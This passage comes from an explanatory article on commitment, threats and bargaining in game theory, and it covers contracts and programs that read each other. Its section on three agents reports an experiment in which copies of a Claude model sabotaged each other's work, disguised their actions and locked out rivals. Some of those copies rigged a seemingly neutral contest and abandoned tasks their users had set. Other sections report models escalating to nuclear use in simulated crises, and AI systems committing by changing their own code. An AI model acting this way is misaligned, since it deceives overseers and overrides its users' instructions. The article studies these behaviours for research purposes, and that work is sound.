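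Howard then let player 1 choose a reply to each of player 2's policies. Suppose player 1 will cooperate if player 2 chooses "match" and defect otherwise. Player 2 gets 3 from "match", 1 from "always defect" and 0 from the other two policies, and so chooses "match". Player 1 also gets 3, compared with 1 from defecting against that policy. Neither gains by changing alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the second metagame. Howard proved that with two players, layers beyond the second add no new stable outcomes.

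The same construction makes the compromise in Chicken stable, but only because each player is prepared to hold course if the other does. Carrying out that threat causes a collision, and the metagame doesn't explain why anybody would do it. The metagame also assumes that player 1 can react to a policy that exists only in player 2's head. Ordinary negotiators usually can't do that, although some computer programs can read each other's decision rules.

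### Brams's theory of moves

The political scientist Steven Brams kept the moves but changed how play begins and ends. In his *theory of moves*, the players start at a cell of the payoff table. Either may switch strategy first, and then they take turns. Play stops when the player whose turn it is decides to stay, or when it returns to the starting cell. The players receive only the payoffs in the final cell.

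Start at the compromise in Chicken, with payoffs of 3 and 3. If the first driver moves, the possible sequence is:

1. The first driver switches to holding: 4, 2.
2. The second driver switches to holding: 0, 0.
3. The first driver switches to yielding: 2, 4.
4. The second driver switches to yielding, which returns play to 3, 3.

Reasoning backwards shows why neither driver leaves the compromise. At the third cell, the second driver would stop and keep 4. The first driver would therefore leave the collision to get 2 instead of 0. Knowing this, the second driver would respond to the first driver's holding by holding too. The first driver can foresee that breaking the compromise leads to 2, less than the 3 it already has, and so stays put. By symmetry, the second driver stays too. Brams calls the compromise a *nonmyopic equilibrium*.

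*Farsightedness in Games* (Brams and Ismail, 2019) examines all 57 two-by-two conflict games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. In 19 of them, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, but in 16 of those 19 it is a nonmyopic equilibrium. In the other three, credible threats can bring about cooperation. *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams, 2001) applies the same theory to the events of 1962.

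These results depend heavily on the rules. In the Chicken example, the drivers pass through a collision unharmed and drive on. If a collision ended the game, the second driver would yield when the first held course, getting 2 instead of 0. The first driver could then break the compromise and get 4.

The prediction also depends on which cell the analyst treats as the start. Suppose the first driver is already holding and the second yielding. The second driver can switch to holding and wait for the first to leave the collision, which reverses the result to 2, 4. If play had started from 2, 4, the same reasoning would reverse it again, and it is unclear why play should stop after one reversal. Stone (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of Game Theory in International Relations*, called the theory "fundamentally flawed". An ordinary game tree requires the same choices about who moves and when play stops,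 but there the analyst has to justify them for each case.

### How often threats work between states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. Such threats are called *compellent* because they aim to change the situation, while *deterrent* threats aim to preserve it. Targets complied in full in 87 cases (41.4%).

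| Who threatened, and how | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilised troops or made another show of force | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 12.5% |
| Challenger was a democracy | 40.0% |
| Challenger was not a democracy | 42.1% |

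Stronger challengers did worse. Sechser suggests that giving in to a powerful state is more dangerous because that state may make further demands. Alternatively, states that would yield to a great power may often do so before it makes an explicit threat, so the data include mainly the stubborn ones. The figures can't separate these explanations, and they don't show that acquiring weapons makes a given threat weaker. The nuclear comparison also rests on only 33 threats, and other research has found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises.

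The figures for shows of force fit the idea that costly signals make threats more believable, but states may also mobilise more readily when they care more about the outcome. Democracies had no advantage, which is further evidence against a large role for audience costs.

Earlier studies found that 50% to 59% of deterrent threats succeeded, compared with 41.4% of compellent threats. One explanation is that giving up a possession is more humiliating than leaving somebody else's alone. Sechser treats the comparison as tentative because states make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. Deterrence is also hard to measure, since a country that doesn't attack may never have intended to.

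### Three agents with incompatible instructions

AI agents can end up in such conflicts without anyone making a threat. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. Only one version could be in use at the end. The copies worked on a shared system for four hours, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

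Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents interfered with each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some when all three agreed on a truce.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or without a settlement |
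| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in various ways |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs |

The agents that reached a truce had usually recognised that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. They left messages explaining the conflict, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. The main obstacle to a truce was a wrong belief about the other side's aims, which a counter-threat could not have corrected.

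More capable agents were not always gentler. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce only after one had locked out the others and then undone the lockout. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the conflict with a performance contest between the languages. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them, though those users might not have agreed to the contest. The truce rate may also be higher than it would be among agents built on different models, since copies of one model tend to reason alike.

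### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put language models in a setting where backing down was much less attractive. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

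The models relied heavily on counter-threats. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, a category that includes threats and signals, and after 18% of actual nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. The most accommodating action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of actions.

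GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight with a fixed last turn. In some games, its opponents had learned to predict restraint and failed to predict a nuclear attack near the end. As in other repeated games with a known end, a player has less reason to protect its reputation near the last round.

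The rules favoured escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and territory decided most games. One scenario warned that appearing weak would set off a cascade of defections by allies. The simulation also included accidents, which could only make a nuclear-level action more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical essay, counts 46 accidents, which caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. By the essay's count, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons or went further in at most 11% of its actions. The 95% figure is much higher because it counts any game in which either side did so at least once.

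Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that the models' training texts encourage escalation. Books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The language of the prompts may matter too. Payne ran every game in English, while *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

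A larger test found much lower rates, though it asked single questions instead of running a whole crisis. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 escalation scenarios, with several variants of each. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. Each model received every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Given this inconsistency, Payne's 21 games are weak evidence that any of the three models has a fixed strategic character.

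## When both sides commit: incompatible demands and commitment races

In a game of Chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel wins only if the other driver can still steer. When both players can bind themselves and neither can see what the other has done, they are playing the demand game from the opening section, with each demand now a commitment to accept nothing less. If the demands total more than 100, both players get nothing.

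Commitments that are free and certain to hold need not do harm. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 are still an equilibrium. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, cites a general proof that giving players such commitments never eliminates an equilibrium outcome of the original game.

However, the players also have to expect the same equilibrium. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to demand 50 or 60. A demand of 50 then earns 25 on average, while a demand of 40 earns 40 for certain. Player 1 does better by demanding 40, but a player who expects the other to demand 40 should demand 60.

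### Attempts that may fail

Real negotiators are rarely sure that an attempt to bind themselves will work. A union leader can stir up the members and still find that they would accept less. The economist Vincent Crawford modeled this uncertainty in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Each player first tries to commit to a demand, then learns how costly it would be to back down, and decides whether to do so. Sometimes the cost is too high for a player to back down.

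A simpler version shows why this leads to breakdowns. Each side may try to bind itself to 80 of the 100 units, and each attempt holds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If one attempt holds, the split is 80/20. If both hold, the players get nothing, and if neither does, they split the units equally. A player's average payoff is:

- 50 + 30*q* if only that player makes an attempt;
- 50 − 30*q* if only the other player does;
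- 50(1 − *q*²) if both do.

Against an opponent who makes no attempt, trying is always better than the 50 a player would get otherwise. Against one who does, trying is better if 50*q*² is less than 30*q*, which means that *q* is below 0.6. Below that level, each player should make the attempt whatever the other does. With *q* = 0.5 the payoffs are:

| | Other attempts | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
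| **Attempt** | 37.5, 37.5 | 65, 35 |
| **Do not attempt** | 35, 65 | 50, 50 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players try to commit, talks break down a quarter of the time, and each expects 37.5 instead of the 50 they would get if neither tried. This happens even though neither has misjudged the odds or the other's aims.

More reliable commitments turn the game into Chicken. If *q* is above 0.6, a player who expects the other to attempt a commitment does better not to attempt one. The game then has two equilibria in which only one player attempts a commitment, and a mixed equilibrium in which each does so with probability 0.6/*q*. In the mixed equilibrium, each player ends up bound 60% of the time, so talks break down in 36% of cases for any *q* above 0.6.

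Crawford's own result is similar. According to Miettinen, if prohibitive costs of backing down are not very likely, then in the only equilibrium both players attempt aggressive commitments that are incompatible if both hold.

### Why the demands become extreme

The threshold of 0.6 depends on the size of the demand. If the players could bind themselves only to 60, trying to commit would be the better reply to an opponent's attempt only for *q* below 0.2. A player who stays flexible against an opponent bound to 60 still gets 40, and would lose that if both were bound. The player has only 20 to lose against an opponent bound to 80, and nothing to lose against one bound to 100.

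Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen built on this effect in 2008. In their model players choose their own demands, and an attempt to commit costs a small amount *c*. The argument has three steps:

1. Nobody commits to 50 or less, because a flexible player would do at least as well without paying *c*.
2. Any two successful commitments are therefore incompatible. The size of a player's demand now matters only when the other side is not bound, so anyone who commits should demand all 100.
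3. Against an opponent who demands everything, a flexible player gets nothing if the opponent's attempt holds, which is no better than a collision. If it fails, a player whose own attempt holds gets 100 instead of 50. An attempt is therefore worthwhile if 50*q*(1 − *q*) is greater than *c*.

Both players demand everything, and talks break down with probability *q*², the chance that both commitment attempts hold. If each attempt holds 90% of the time, 81% of negotiations fail and each player expects only 9.5 units, less the cost of the attempt. This result depends on the small cost, because it rules out the harmless commitments to 50 that could otherwise have prevented breakdown.

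The conclusion depends on what the players can see. Miettinen describes later work in which the second player observes the first player's attempt to commit, and the exact demand, before deciding whether to commit too. The first player then leaves the second enough to make a counter-attempt unattractive. With *q* = 0.8 in the example, the first player demands 87.5, leaving 12.5, and the second stays flexible. The split is very unequal, but there is no breakdown. As with Bagwell's plants, errors in observing the demand may bring the conflict back.

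The outcome also depends on how long commitments last. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments decay at random, and a player whose commitment has decayed can make another. Both players still begin with incompatible positions, but they agree once one of the commitments has decayed, so the waste takes the form of delay. Faster decay makes the terms more equal.

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) shows that if commitments last for only one round of alternating offers, the players agree without delay. The proposer has no need to make a costly commitment, since she can simply propose what she wants. The responder commits and takes everything above what the proposer could get by waiting. This reverses the first-mover advantage in Rubinstein's model. With many possible rounds, tiny commitment costs and a discount factor of 0.9 for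 both players, the first proposer gets about 47% of the surplus, instead of 53% in Rubinstein's model.

Adding parties to a negotiation can make matters worse if all of them must agree. In *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg found that a wasteful equilibrium always exists under a unanimity rule. In an earlier version, they found that parties agree immediately under majority rule, because a proposer can leave the most stubborn party out of the winning coalition.

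#### People who can both commit

In the laboratory, people have handled mutual commitment better than these models suggest. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs divide 12 euros in an ultimatum game. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, only the responder could make a binding and visible commitment to a minimum share beforehand. In another, both players could do so at the same time.

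In the first version, a selfish responder should have committed to 10 of the 12 euros, but most responders committed to about half or a little more. When both sides could commit, they stayed close to an even split, although the proposers had nothing to gain from a commitment. In late rounds, players lost almost no money in either version, while the ordinary ultimatum game remained wasteful.

These results fit the idea that an even split is a focal point. They don't directly test the 2008 model, because commitments in the experiment never failed. The players also had one obvious standard of fairness, which many negotiations lack.

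### When backing down is possible but costly

A commitment may also penalize a concession without ruling it out. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo 1996), two players announce demands for shares of a pie of size 1 and face a known penalty for retreating. Suppose player *i* loses *k*ᵢ for each unit by which the final share falls short of the demand. If the demands are incompatible, Nash's product rule, with these penalties included, determines who gives way.

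To find the equilibrium, start from compatible shares *z*₁ and *z*₂ and let player 1 ask for slightly more. Somebody must now give way. Each unit conceded costs player *i* the unit itself plus *k*ᵢ, which is a proportional loss of (1 + *k*ᵢ)/*z*ᵢ. Because Nash's rule maximises a product, it makes the player with the smaller proportional loss yield. Neither player can gain by asking for more only if the two proportional losses are equal, so player 1's share is

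*z*₁ = (1 + *k*₁)/(2 + *k*₁ + *k*₂)

Equal costs give an even split. With *k*₁ = 3 and *k*₂ = 1, player 1 gets two-thirds. The players ask for exactly these shares, so neither incurs a cost, even though the costs determine the split.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaced Nash's rule with a second decision. After incompatible demands, each player either sticks to their own or accepts what the other has left them, and if both stick, both get nothing. Many divisions can now be equilibria, but only if

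*k*₂/(1 + *k*₁) ≤ *z*₂/*z*₁ ≤ (1 + *k*₂)/*k*₁

An example with 100 units shows why a high cost of conceding helps the player who bears it. Let the cost per unit conceded again be 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, and suppose they are about to split the units equally. Player 1 then raises the demand to 70, so the two demands overlap by 20. Accepting 50 would now cost player 1 60, for a payoff of −10, so player 1 would rather have no deal. Player 2 can accept the remaining 30 at a cost of 20 and keep 10, so player 2 prefers giving in to having no deal. An even split therefore cannot be an equilibrium. If player 2 demanded 70 instead, accepting 50 would still leave player 2 with 30, and player 2 would have to retreat.

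Player 1 can't take everything, however, because leaving player 2 with almost nothing to lose lets player 2 commit to a demand too. Suppose player 1 expects 90 and player 2 expects 10, and player 2 then raises the demand to 25. Retreating would now leave player 2 with −5, while player 1 can accept 75, lose 45 and still keep 30.

| Cost per unit conceded (player 1, player 2) | Player 1's possible share |
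|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 33% to 67% |
| 3, 1 | 60% to 80% |
| 30, 10 | 73% to 76% |

As both costs rise in the same ratio, the range shrinks towards a single division. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extended the model to an unlimited number of rounds with fresh demands in each. If the players can always talk themselves out of an outcome that is worse for both, they agree at once. When conceding is very costly, the split approaches

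*z*₁/*z*₂ = (*k*₁/*k*₂) × (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the discount factors. Patience therefore helps as it does in Rubinstein's model, and so does a relatively high cost of conceding.

This limit is the solution Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, which keeps the players' gains in a fixed proportion, rather than Nash's. The difference matters when the players value the same thing differently. Suppose the players are equally patient, have equal costs of conceding and must divide 100 chips, each worth 3 dollars to player 1 and 1 dollar to player 2. Nash's rule gives each player 50 chips. Dutta's model gives 25 to player 1 and 75 to player 2, so each gets 75 dollars.

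Players who coordinate less well may start with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds before they agree. The delay is still limited, at least if players would lose enough by conceding. These results differ from those of Crawford's model largely because of what the players know. In Muthoo's and Dutta's models, everybody knows how much each side would lose by retreating, so the players can work out who would give way. Players in Crawford's model don't know this, and each hopes that the other will turn out to be the one who can retreat.

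The costs can come from voters, from an employer who punishes a negotiator for yielding, or from loss of face. They may be easier to escape than the models assume. Dutta cites talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters from 1985 to 1988. Canada's public claim to sovereignty at first left its negotiators little room for compromise. In a later round they in effect retreated, but less visibly, by sidestepping the question of sovereignty.

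### Commitment races

In all these models, the players understand the game before they commit. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that players may have a reason to commit before they understand it. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Such agents are "bullies" that threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" that give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more.

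Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. "First" here refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, not to clock time. An agent that has learned of another's commitment will adapt to it, so each would like to commit before learning about the others. But an agent that commits early knows less about which commitments are wise.

Suppose each of two agents can adopt a crude rule now or think first. If only one acts now, it gets 80 and the other adapts and gets 20. If both think first, they find a fair agreement and get 50 each. If both act now, their rules clash half the time and they get nothing. The rest of the time they get 50 each, so each averages 25. Acting now is better whatever the other does (80 rather than 50 if the other thinks first, 25 rather than 20 if it acts now). The agents are in another Prisoner's Dilemma, since both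 would do better if both thought first. If crude rules clashed more than 60% of the time, the game would be Chicken instead, and an agent that expected the other to act now would do better to think first.

Even rules meant to be fair can conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier case where a regulation prevented player 2 from receiving more than 50 of 100 units, Nash's solution gave each player 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave player 1 about 67. If each player insists on the solution that favours them, their demands total about 117 units, more than the 100 available. The systems may discover this only when they meet years later and can no longer change their rules.

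Costly fights of this kind are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo doubted that this is much comfort. A person can't easily make a lifelong vow binding, but an AI system might do it by changing its code. An AI system may also be harder to retaliate against and may care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo did not predict disaster as the normal outcome and was not certain that the problem was big. The case for taking it seriously rests on the stakes and the logic of the game, not on any observed race between AI systems.

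### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Seeing the disaster coming may not lead a capable agent to choose a better commitment, because foresight alone doesn't solve a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kokotajlo adds that agents face pressure to commit early, before they have become as wise as they could be. Kokotajlo hopes that an agent foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for too many other bad arguments to do much damage, but would not rely on this. Rushing may also be the best reply to an opponent who rushes, in which case it isn't foolish.

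#### Updateless decisions

An ordinary agent takes in the evidence and then chooses the best action. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before it had any evidence, even if another action now looks better. Suppose a threatener can predict how an agent will respond. Threats are then worth making only if the agent's policy is to give in. An updateless agent therefore refuses, even when a threat has arrived and giving in would now be better for it. It deters threats as a vow to refuse would, but doesn't need to make the vow before the threat arrives.

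This helps against threateners who predict correctly, but it doesn't tell two updateless agents how to divide 100 units. If each initially believes that the other would probably accept 20, each may adopt the policy of insisting on 80. When they meet and discover the mistake, both keep to their policies, although an ordinary agent would give way to save something. Whether they clash depends on the beliefs they started with, and no later evidence can prevent it.

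For this reason Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, which agents have an incentive to do as soon as possible. No real agent can work out all the consequences of a policy before adopting it, so it must decide how long to think first, and it again has an incentive to commit before others do. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless after learning of the idea, and was later glad that he could not make the resolution binding.

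#### A mandatory delay

Designers could also build a waiting period into commitments. Suppose every commitment is public and takes effect four days after its announcement, and its maker can withdraw it until then. One agent announces a demand for 80 on Monday and the other does the same on Tuesday. The first commitment takes effect on Friday. The second agent can still withdraw until Saturday, and does so because 20 is better than nothing.

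The delay prevents the collision but leaves the advantage with whoever announces first. If both announce simultaneously, they also have to decide simultaneously whether to withdraw, and are back in Chicken. The rule also has to bind everybody, because an agent that could secretly skip the waiting period would beat those that observed it. A delay measured in days does little if agents can predict each other's commitments before anyone announces them.

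#### Is the problem easily solved?

In April 2025, a post called *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligent AI (ASI) need not rush to commit. The post considers agents that may never meet and influence each other only by simulating what the other would do. Such an agent can think for as long as it likes if it settles its own commitment before looking at the other's, because a threat it hasn't yet seen can't influence its choice.

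Two agents that choose blindly may still ask for too much, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the overlap between their demands. Suppose both demand 51% of a pie. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty increases the other, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and each agent ends up with 47%. If both demanded 60%, the same rule would leave each with only 20%, so it works well only if their guesses about a fair division are close.

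The extra half-point keeps the agents from being greedy. Without it, an agent that demanded 70% from an opponent demanding 51% would still get 49%, the most it could have got with a compatible demand. The extra half-point cuts the greedy agent's share to 28% and leaves its opponent with 9%.

The author began to doubt the argument within days. On 13 April the author gave it a 75% chance of working, because an agent still deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side accurately. A potentially fatal flaw emerged three days later. Suppose an opponent has irrevocably committed itself without knowing how the agent would respond. Yielding saves something and can't have encouraged the opponent's choice, so an exception for such opponents seems sensible. But if agents generally make this exception, committing without first considering the other side's response becomes advantageous,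 which restarts the commitment race.

The author still thought that the penalties could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. A commenter on the post argued that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If agents commonly exploited others this way, the others would learn to suspect every rock and refuse it. The author conceded that this might better explain why races end fairly. But it works only if an agent deciding whether to become a rock can anticipate the refusal, and a simple agent may be unable to simulate a more complex one. The author tentatively answered that a complex agent may decide by simpler rules, some of which a simple agent could predict.

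## Conditional commitments: contracts and programs that read each other

A *conditional commitment* is a binding rule that makes one player's action depend on another's action or rule, such as "I will cooperate if you will". It can help a player avoid both the risk of incompatible demands that comes with committing blindly and the risk of having to accept whatever the other player leaves that comes with waiting. But if both players adopt this rule, it doesn't settle what they do, because the rules hold whether both cooperate or neither does. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, points out that no finite amount of working through the two rules selects one of these outcomes over the other. Players therefore need a way to resolve this circularity as well as a way to make their rules binding.

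### Contracts and mediators

An enforceable contract does both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. Suppose a contract requires anyone who defects alone to pay the other player 3, and takes effect only if both sign. The payoffs under the contract are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
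|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and any payment above 2 would have the same effect. Signing is also safe, because if the other player doesn't sign, the contract has no force and both defect as before. The contract already contains this condition, so neither player needs to make their signature depend on the other's.

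Requiring both players to sign the contract matters. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma will not cooperate if each can only make one-sided promises of payment.

A contract of this kind needs somebody who can observe the moves and collect the payment. A *mediator* can work without payments by offering to move on the players' behalf under a rule it publishes beforehand. If both players delegate to it, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that one. When the other player delegates, delegating yields 3 and any other choice yields at most 1. When the other player doesn't, delegating yields the same as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by choosing a move directly, provided the mediator follows its published rule.

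### Programs that read each other

Players also don't need an outside party if each can inspect how the other will decide. Nigel Howard's metagames assumed that a player could react to another player's private policy, and computer programs make this assumption realistic. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard (not Nigel Howard) and credits the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz with developing it in 2004.

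In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the text of the other as input and outputs a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. The players still need a guarantee that the program they read is the one that will play.

#### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Comparing the texts takes a finite number of steps and doesn't require running either program, so it avoids circularity.

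If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If only one does, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit it.

The weakness of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is that it responds to wording rather than behaviour. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if someone in another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions defect against each other. Even adding a comment, which doesn't affect how the program runs, prevents cooperation.

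#### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one within a set length, and defects otherwise. If the other program always cooperates, it finds a short proof. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so it finds no proof for a program that always defects, and no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

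When the program meets its own copy, it doesn't need an endless chain of proofs that it will find a proof, though it may seem to. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which applies to any statement P and any proof system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

1. Let P be "this program cooperates with its copy".
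2. If P has a proof, the search will find it and the program will cooperate. So if P is provable, P is true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 just by examining the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

A short argument explains step 4. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose that L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, and by combining this fact with L it can prove P. By step 3, P is then true. We have shown that if L is provable, P is true, which is L itself. This proves L, so L is provable and P is true.

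Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version for limited searches and shows that the copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. Unlike Tennenholtz's program, these programs don't need identical texts to cooperate.

The same theorem can produce defection. Suppose a more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of this program find a proof that they will defect, so both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also settled the open problem of what happens when the trusting program meets the suspicious one. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns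 any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since no program can exploit the suspicious one, it must be the one that defects.

#### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each run starts another and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this endless loop by adding randomness. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its action.

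When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one run cooperates without simulating its opponent. Each earlier run then copies that move, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.1, the chain is ten runs long on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. This program copies a simulated move instead, so it works in a single encounter.

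A program that always defects can exploit the blind cooperation, getting 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. This average is no higher than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 1/2.

That limit is too generous if the other program can toss coins. Let *p* be the probability that it cooperates in any one run. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the other player's average payoff is

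1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*p* − (1 − ε)*p*²

This equals 3 when *p* = 1. But with ε = 1/2, a program that cooperates half of the time averages 3.125. For programs that randomise independently, always cooperating is the best reply if and only if ε is at most 1/3. A smaller ε gives more protection but makes the simulations longer.

Three or more players create another difficulty. If each run simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, so the number of runs can grow without end when ε is small. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many further layers of simulation a run may start. Each simulation gets a lower limit than the run that started it, so programs can simulate several others and still finish.

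| Program | Cooperates if | Against a reworded copy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The texts are identical | Defects | Reacts to irrelevant changes |
| Proof | It can prove that the other cooperates | Cooperates, if the search is long enough | Proofs may be too hard to find |
| Simulation | A test run cooperates, or by chance | Cooperates | Must be able to run the other program |

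Players don't have to use the same method to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a simulating program and a proof-seeking program cooperate with each other, and that this pair is also an equilibrium.

### The commitment folk theorem

Conditional commitments can support much more than mutual cooperation. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, covers any two-player game in which the players can first choose conditional commitments. It proves that they can reach, in equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs that they could achieve together and that gives each at least their minimax payoff, the lowest the other can force on them. Either player may decline to make a commitment.

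Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs. The method is much the same as in the folk theorem for repeated games. Each commitment prescribes the agreed behaviour if the other player makes the expected commitment, and punishment otherwise. But here the players don't need to be patient or meet again, because the punishment is part of the same move.

Like its counterpart for repeated games, the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player gains by replacing only their own. Uneven bargains can also be equilibria, such as the one with average payoffs of 4 and 1.5 from the repeated game. To get that result, player 1 can use a program that defects half of the time against a program that always cooperates with it, and all the time against any other.

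But player 2 can submit the mirror image of that program. Each program then rejects the other, and both players get 1. This is the problem of incompatible demands again. Programs that read each other's code make an agreement enforceable, but the players have to choose their programs first. Unless the programs can renegotiate, the players still need a common idea of which bargain to aim for.

#### Which programs would spread?

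Duclaux and colleagues looked for an answer by simulating evolution. They took eight programs, including the proof-seeking one, and worked out how every pair would behave in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines.

The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, both always defect and get 0. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both cooperate in 11 out of 18 cases and each averages 1.5. The proof-seeking program is the only one that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

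Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which a program becomes more common if it earns more than average. Every starting population of eight programs they tried ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of those with a library of ten. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption about that question, 95.9% of the eight-program populations reached full cooperation.

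This is encouraging for a choice between cooperation and defection, but it provides little evidence about how players would divide a surplus, because none of the eight programs was designed to insist on an uneven bargain such as 4 and 1.5.

### Partial information

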